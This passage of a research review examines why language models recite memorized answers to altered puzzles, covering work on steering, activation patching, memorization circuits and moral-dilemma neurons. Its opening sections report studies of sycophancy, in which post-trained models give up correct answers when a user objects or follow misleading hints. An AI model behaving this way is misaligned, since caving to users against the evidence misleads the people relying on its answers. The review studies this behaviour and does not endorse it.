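The comparison starts after preference training, so it cannot show what preference training did. Gupta and colleagues measured that stage directly in Zephyr, another chat model, whose susceptibility rose by 0.049, too little to distinguish from chance. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open model families: giving up a right answer when challenged, agreeing with a user's opinions, and flattering the user in personal advice. After instruction tuning, the models' sycophancy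 scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeing replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. That condition depends on the base model's replies and on the reward, so training could amplify an existing tendency in one model and leave it unchanged in another. Tülu's final model was 0.15 to 0.16 more susceptible than Meta's chat model, although both started from the same base.

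### A tendency that post-training does create

Yao and colleagues found that post-training does create a related form of sycophancy. They separated how firmly a model holds its answer (the lead) from how far a user's claim moves it (the push). The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer against the option the user names, and the push is how much the claim reduces the lead. The model can switch only if the push is at least as large as the lead. The lead corresponds to the prior and the push to the weight of the evidence, but nobody measured these two separately for Memo Trap.

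Across 13 checkpoints, a claim in the prompt shifted every base model's preferences between answers, and a professor's claim usually shifted them more than an unreliable stranger's. Post-training multiplied the preferred answer's lead over the alternative by about two to twenty, so a chat model might switch answers less often than its base model even though the claim shifted its preferences just as much.

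The three base models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept their answers when the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, and this was already true after instruction tuning. Chen and colleagues found that models use different attention heads to process this kind of objection than to process a stated opinion. A base model's sensitivity to hints therefore doesn't predict whether it would also give in to an objection.

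### Tests that failed

Gupta and colleagues set criteria for many of their tests before running them, and they report that the results did not meet 13 of those criteria. These seven bear most directly on their explanation.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping the middle layers has more than twice the effect of the strongest control | Not met in Tülu, where random sets that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74% of the difference |
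| Matching the checkpoints' attention to the cue moves at least 60% of the difference in all four cases | One case reached 51% |
| Changing attention at the reader heads alone moves at least 60% | 36% to 37% in OLMo, nothing in Tülu |
| In base models, more attention to the cue in the middle layers raises susceptibility at every step | In OLMo it fell at the last step |
| Readers attend more to the cued letter after reinforcement learning, with t above 2 | t was 1.1 in Tülu on the original cues |
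| Patching restores at least half of the answers given up after an objection | 44% in Llama |
| A correlation of −0.8 or stronger, across five models reached through an API, between caving and the right answer's remaining lead | −0.58 |

The first failure has a plausible explanation, because layer 17 contains Tülu's main writer. In a second round, the researchers drew 20 random sets per model that avoided this layer, the reader layers and the middle layers, and none moved as much as 30%. But they had noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions they used in this round, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction that succeeded the first time. The result for the reader heads is harder to explain, because changing their attention in Tülu should have had some effect if they controlled how strongly a model follows a hint. The researchers kept their rules in a project log with no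 outside timestamps, so nobody else can confirm when they wrote them.

### From explicit hints to familiar phrases

An altered puzzle is like a question with a misleading hint in that part of the prompt draws the model towards a particular wrong answer. Text can have this effect without stating that the answer is right. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B.

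Misleading hints differ from altered puzzles mainly in where the wrong answer comes from. A hint puts it in the prompt, so an attention head can copy it. The river-crossing puzzle mentions a wolf, a goat and a cabbage but not seven crossings, so the model has to retrieve that number from its weights. Heads that copy from the prompt could trigger this retrieval by passing on the familiar nouns, but they could not supply the number. The altered surgeon riddle and the car wash question fall between these cases. Their prompts contain the wrong answer ("mother" or "walk") but also the right one, so copying alone cannot explain the model's choice.

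The circuit may not generalize well to questions with open answers, even when the hint is explicit. On trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, patching the circuit restored 15.6% of the lost answers in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama 3.1 8B it restored 4 of 56, only one more than the best random set. Chen and colleagues' earlier group of heads generalized better. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same for trivia and multiple-choice questions, and the group also responded to opinions that described an answer without naming it. These heads are therefore better candidates for a role in recitation, though all these tests still included a user's opinion.

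Written reasoning may also affect misleading hints and altered puzzles differently. When Tülu 3 8B reasoned before answering, the rate at which it gave in to misleading hints fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Most altered puzzles are closer to arithmetic, since a model can work out the answer. But a hint such as "I think the answer is B" offers only an answer, which a correct calculation will contradict, while a famous puzzle also supplies a method that the model can follow in its reasoning.

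Suppressing the cue would also remove some of its benefit. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75% of the increase in caving caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), which tested many of the same attention heads, reports a similar limit for a training method. Familiar wording is usually a good guide, because most people who ask about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage want the standard solution. A model that learned to ignore familiar wording might do worse on the original puzzles.

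Experimenters could use the patching method on altered puzzles. They would write two multiple-choice versions of an altered puzzle, one in the familiar wording and one in a new setting, with the options in the same order, and patch attention heads from the second into the first. The prompts could differ in length, because the patch affects only the last token. If the heads that respond to hints restored the right answer, and Chen and colleagues' label swap showed that they were not just general answering heads, familiar wording would probably act through the same heads as a hint. If only other heads restored it, recitation would need a separate explanation, even in models that also follow hints.

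## What steering and patching show about recall inside the model

The wrong answer to an altered puzzle usually comes from training, not the prompt, so explaining it requires some idea of how recall works inside a model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in the residual stream controls whether a model reasons or recalls. If they are right, a model that recites an old answer has activations too far towards the recall end of that direction, and shifting them towards reasoning might get it to use the changed detail.

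### One direction for reasoning and recall

To find the direction, Hong and colleagues collected questions that call for reasoning, such as the value of (5+2)×3, and questions that call for recall, such as the capital of the USA. They ran both sets through a model and recorded the residual stream, h, at the last token of each question. In each layer they then subtracted one average from the other:

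r = (average h over reasoning questions) − (average h over recall questions).

An experimenter can add a multiple of r to the stream or remove the part of the stream that lies along it:

adding: h′ = h + αr

removing: h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh.

The number α sets the strength of the shift, and a negative α shifts towards recall. The vector r̂ is r rescaled to length one, and r̂ᵀh is how far h extends along that direction. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 1) for recall questions, so r is (4, 0). If a question has h = (3, 4), steering with α = 0.05 changes h to (3.2, 4), and removing the direction changes it to (0, 4).

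Reasoning questions mostly had positive values along the direction and recall questions negative ones. Removing the direction sets every question's value to zero, between the two groups, which is not the same as switching the model to recall. The accuracy results come from adding the direction instead.

Hong and colleagues steered the base versions of four models towards recall on the recall tests and towards reasoning on the reasoning tests, choosing the size of α for each on separate validation questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after steering. MMLU-Pro is a ten-option test across many subjects, PopQA asks for facts, and C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions, from which they used the humanities section. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, and MGSM translates such problems into other languages.

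| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall part | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
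| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Steering raised 22 of the 24 scores and left two unchanged. The large gains were mostly on MMLU-Pro, and more than half of the changes on the other tests were 1.2 points or less. The comparison did not include steering with a random direction of the same length, which would show how much of the gain depends on this particular direction.

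It is uncertain what the direction represents because of how Hong and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro questions. GPT-4o gave each question a score from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 counted as reasoning questions. Its instructions were to add 0.5 if the question contained numbers and 0.3 for each calculation, and to subtract 0.4 if the answer appeared word for word in science textbooks. An example in the instructions, a legal question that needs several steps of argument, scored only 0.35. The direction may therefore partly separate questions with numbers from questions without them. In Llama 3, a question's position along the direction had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score, but we would also expect a high correlation if the direction partly tracked numbers. Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the two groups across subjects, languages and question formats.

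Steering gives better evidence of a cause than correlation does, but one of the steering results is weaker than it looks. The experiment used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Shifting these questions to the side that matched the score raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Since all the original answers were wrong, any disturbance could only raise accuracy, and a model that picked a new option at random would be right about one time in ten.

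### What this says about altered problems

In one test, Hong and colleagues steered models on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems. The new versions change numbers and other details, so the original method still works but usually gives a different answer. Steering towards reasoning raised accuracy on both sets. Steering towards recall lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight shift towards recall (α = −0.05) raised GSM8K scores a little. The researchers infer that the models had probably seen GSM8K in training and partly relied on memory to answer it.

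The frequency account predicts this result, since recall helps with problems that were in the training text but helps little once the numbers change. However, the comparison measures only accuracy, so some wrong answers may not have been recited.

A different example suggests that steering towards reasoning might not help with altered puzzles. Hong and colleagues asked Llama 3 how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels if a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. The speed is still v, because it depends on the air, not the frequency. The model wrote that the wavelength would be a quarter as long and answered v/4. When Hong and colleagues steered the model towards recall, it answered correctly. They call the original error overthinking.

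This error resembles o1's use of remainders on the altered chameleon puzzle, where the model also carried out a familiar calculation that the question did not need. A recited method can involve plenty of reasoning, so it has no obvious place on a scale from recall to reasoning. The direction also comes from comparing two kinds of question, rather than two ways of answering the same question. Finding a direction for recitation would require taking altered problems of one kind and subtracting the average for those the model answered by reciting from the average for those it worked out.

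In three of the four model families, base models and their instruction-tuned versions had very similar patterns along the direction from layer to layer. Hong and colleagues suggest that the distinction developed in pretraining. This matters for the script account because, if base models already have this kind of recall, preference training did not create it. Preference training could still have added set responses to moral topics, which none of these tests covered.

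The direction does not separate the frequency account from the cue account, because by the last token the residual stream combines everything the model has taken from the prompt. A position near the recall end of the direction could be due to overall familiarity or to one phrase. An experimenter could mask one phrase at a time to see which moves the position most.

### Whether the direction stays the same

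The title of Hong and colleagues' paper suggests that the direction is a permanent feature of a model. A training method called DiRL treats it as one, extracting the direction once from the base model and using it as a fixed reference throughout reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether the direction stays fixed, using Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B and a version that someone else had trained further on GSM8K with reinforcement learning.

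Question length could have explained the separation. When Nabi compared mathematics problems with questions from PopQA, length alone predicted a question's type about 96.5% of the time. He therefore built a set of 200 reasoning and 200 factual questions with similar lengths, on which length predicted the type only 65% of the time. The direction in the best layer predicted the type 99.75% of the time, no worse than a classifier that could use all 1,024 numbers in the stream.

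But a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, was right 96% of the time, making about 16 errors on 400 questions compared with one for the direction. The model's internal values contain slightly more information about the type of question than the vocabulary does, but vocabulary and subject could still account for most of the separation. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating these groups of questions and does not claim that it causes reasoning.

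He then compared the directions before and after reinforcement learning using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Separation of the two groups, base model, best layer | 99.75% |
| Separation of the two groups, after reinforcement learning, best layer | 99.5% |
| Cosine between old and new direction, average over 28 layers | 0.45 |
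| Lowest cosine, around layer 15 | 0.17 |

The new model still separated the groups almost perfectly, but along a direction about 63 degrees from the old one (a cosine of 0.45). The two directions are related, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. In the last layer, the average cosine between a question's residual stream before and after training was only 0.49, so the change was not specific to reasoning and recall.

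Nabi did not steer either model, so his results don't show whether the old direction would still change the answers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives some reason to think it might. The researchers trained vectors to improve a model's reasoning when added to the stream, and the vectors often kept part of their effect in closely related models. They also found a limit on using one direction throughout a model. The shift caused by a vector in an early layer changed as it passed through the network and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers.

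To test the script account by comparing a base model with its chatbot, an experimenter would have to compute the direction separately for each model and check that each direction changes its model's behaviour. If they applied the base model's direction to the chatbot, a weaker effect could mean that training had rotated the direction, not that it had changed how much the model recalls.

Steering can succeed for a trivial reason. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that the vector in the last layer worked mainly by making opening words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting the reply with these words produced about three quarters of the gain. Such a vector improves reasoning by getting the model to begin a worked solution, so we learn little from it about how the model chooses between reasoning and recall.

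*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested directions found with a different method, the sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. The researchers strengthened three features of Gemma 3 12B that seemed linked to reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20% and 10% for two of the features and did not change for the third. On a set of hard science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. A feature that is active when a model reasons therefore doesn't necessarily help it reason.

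### Starting and continuing a memorized passage

If a model recites an old solution because it has stored the text, it has to leave a memorized passage partway through to solve an altered puzzle. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the components that start a recitation and those that keep it going. They gave GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with published training data, the first 50 tokens of each of about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 4,047 of them.

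They then shortened the opening of each memorized excerpt until the model stopped reproducing the rest. With one more token from the original, the model would recite the excerpt again. The researchers built two comparisons around the length at which recitation stopped.

To study how the model starts reciting a passage, Lasy and colleagues compared pairs of similar sentences. In one pair, the model continues a sentence about a South Korean fencer with "who", but the memorized text has a full stop there. The model does predict a full stop after an unrelated sentence about a South Korean sprinter, which it has not memorized. Lasy and colleagues patched activity from the sprinter sentence into the fencer sentence and looked for the connections that led the model to predict the full stop.

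The comparison for continuing a passage used one opening with two different next tokens. One came from the memorized text, and the other was the model's preferred token, which leads away from that text.

Only 141 connections, or 0.43% of those in the model, reproduced most of the effect in the comparison for starting a memorized passage, and only 14 did so for continuing one. Random sets had almost no effect. Using the 141 starting connections on the continuing task cut the model's accuracy on the memorized token from 97% to about 13%. On the starting task, the 14 continuing connections could weaken the preference for the memorized token but could not raise that token's own score. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the components that start a memorized passage can also maintain it, but those that only maintain it cannot start one.

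Stopping the model from reciting a memorized passage was also easier than getting it to resume. On computer code from GitHub, patching the 14 connections lowered accuracy on the memorized token from 77.6% to 10.2%. Patching in the other direction, to bring the model back to the memorized text, raised accuracy only from 9.9% to 12.8%.

Lasy and colleagues chose points where the model was already about to leave the passage, so it was unusually easy to disturb there. A changed detail may therefore stop a recitation less easily than their result suggests. A famous puzzle also continues with familiar wording after the changed detail, and each familiar phrase could restart the recitation.

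Some of the results may also have little to do with memory. In one example, a memorized text says that someone "is a Pakistani field hockey" player, while the model prefers "politician" to "field". After "politician", "hockey" would make no sense, so any competent model would stop predicting it. In the comparison for starting, the sprinter sentence was not memorized, so the connections may carry an ordinary preference for a full stop. The circuits also worked poorly when the researchers replaced activity with zeros or averages instead of values from the matched sentences. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, a 2026 paper that uses patching on computer code, repeats the general caution that patching shows a causal contribution in one setup, not the whole algorithm.

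In earlier work on the same model, which Lasy and colleagues summarize, Stoehr and colleagues found an attention head in an early layer that attends to rare tokens and has an important role in memorized paragraphs. This finding fits altered puzzles best. If unusual words trigger recall of a stored text, then a combination such as "wolf", "goat" and "cabbage" could do so even when much of the surrounding wording has changed. This favours the cue account of how recall begins, but the text must already be stored, as the frequency account requires.

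Stoehr and colleagues also found that memorized paragraphs were hard to change by editing the model's weights. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small, easily disrupted trigger might start the recall of text stored across the network. That would explain both results, but nobody has tested it. All of this work used a small base model, so it doesn't test the script account.

### When the prompt contradicts a memorized fact

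Researchers had studied a simpler conflict between memory and the prompt before anyone looked for a general recall direction. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked them to name Poland's capital. They could answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from memory. The researchers made almost 63,000 prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with other capitals, and tested the Pythia and GPT-2 base models.

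Pythia's training text is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each name appeared in it. The experiments on famous puzzles had no such counts. The models gave the memorized capital more often when the country was common in the training text, as the frequency account predicts. Larger models also gave it more often, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters. Memo Trap found a similar trend with quotations.

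Models repeated an obscure false capital, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, more readily than a well-known one such as Beijing. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply favoured common words. One possible reason is that a model has learned a strong link between Beijing and China, which makes it harder to connect the city with another country. If so, the frequency of the link matters rather than the frequency of the answer. This fits the version of the frequency explanation needed for altered puzzles, in which the old answer is likely only alongside the old wording.

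The frequency result is a correlation, and common countries also differ from rare ones in other ways. To look for causes, Yu and colleagues measured how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B raised the score of the memorized city relative to the city in the prompt. They chose one head that favoured the memorized city (head 7 in layer 15) and one that favoured the city in the prompt (head 14 in layer 19), and multiplied their outputs by different factors.

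The strongest intervention multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7. The model then gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorized city 4% of the time. A negative factor reverses the head's effect instead of just switching it off, so this result shows that the head can control the choice, but not that it normally determines it. Getting the model to give memorized answers more often was harder, and the heads' effect did not always carry over to other tasks.

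Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a broader set of facts and worked mainly on GPT-2 small. They chose 10,000 facts that the model completed correctly without a false statement in the prompt, then added one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 gave the false answer 96% of the time instead of reciting the true one. However, the word "Redefine" prompts the model to use the new fact, and the model only has to copy a word. In an altered puzzle, it usually has to work out the new answer.

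More surprisingly, they found that the heads that favoured the true fact attended to the false word in the prompt ("Google") and mostly lowered its score, instead of raising the score of "Apple". A head can therefore attend to a changed detail and push the model away from it. An experimenter testing the cue account should measure how the heads affect the answer, because attention to "two chickens" could easily be misinterpreted.

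Ortu and colleagues raised the share of true answers to about 50% by strengthening the attention of a few of these heads to the false word. This figure comes from *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which compares their work with that of Yu and colleagues. The paper also describes other work on one of the heads, the seventh in GPT-2's tenth layer, which suppresses copying words from earlier in the prompt.

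Another reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia but found that individual heads were much less specialized in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Methods that depend on finding one memory head may therefore work less well on current models, in which recall may be spread over many heads.

The method could still help separate the frequency account from the cue account, which requires measuring separately how strongly the model favours the old answer and how much weight it gives the changed detail. The outputs of the attention heads add up in the residual stream, so an experimenter can estimate how strongly some heads push towards the old answer and how strongly others push against it because of the changed detail. Yu and colleagues' measure would have to be adapted somewhat, because a puzzle's solution is rarely a single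 word and some heads affect the answer only through other heads.

### Studies of puzzles and moral dilemmas

Nobody appears to have steered or patched a language model while it answered a well-known problem with a decisive detail changed, except on the arithmetic problems in GSM-Symbolic. The closest work on moral dilemmas is *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the neurons that were most active as the model answered variants of the trolley problem.

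Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce, a platform that gives each neuron an AI-generated description based on the text that activates it most. Of 54 moral prompts, 31 were versions of the trolley problem. Fifteen of these changed the mechanism for diverting the trolley, and the other 16 changed the identities of the people. All 31 kept the choice between one life and five. The researchers then checked how many of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics and how highly these neurons ranked.

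About 5% of the neurons had such descriptions for both trolley problems and other moral prompts. But the highest-ranked one was typically third for the trolley problems and ninth for the other prompts. Some of the most prominent neurons' descriptions matched the setting, such as the mechanism in the prompt. The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley variants, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. It also expressed less confidence in several of the versions that changed people's identities.

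From this pattern, Dasdan and colleagues propose a "vocabulary-trap hypothesis", in which incidental words activate neurons linked to a subject, and these neurons change the verdict even though the moral content is the same. In recitation, by contrast, the content changes but the answer stays the same. Both would follow if wording influenced the answer more than content did, so the hypothesis is close to the cue account.

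Dasdan and colleagues point out that their study cannot confirm this. They only observed the neurons, and a neuron that responds to the word "lever" may have no effect on the verdict. They also kept only one reply per prompt and did not check the neuron descriptions on these prompts. The 11 indefinite replies would fit a script of hedging on moral questions, but we can't tell whether post-training produced them without a base model for comparison.

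Liga and colleagues give another reason to distrust such labels. They found features in sparse autoencoders that seemed to separate moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these responded to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the prompt described. A researcher who strengthened one of them and saw a verdict change might conclude that the model had a store of moral rules, when the feature mostly detected a word.

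Liga and colleagues also tested for causal effects by removing the ten attention heads most important for moral verdicts on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test cases. This reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The same ten heads attended to the few words that distinguished the better version of a phrase from the worse one.

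So in ordinary short phrases, a changed word reaches the components that produce the verdict. This makes it unlikely that models ignore "rightfully" or "dead" because they can't use such words in a moral judgement. Repeating the measurement on the trolley problem with five dead people would show whether the changed word still reaches those heads when it appears in a famous dilemma. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) traced biases in a small network to particular stages of its computation, but that network can't be used to test this. It was trained from scratch on millions of trolley-style choices from the Moral Machine survey, which did not include the text of the original dilemma, so it has no memorized answer to recite.
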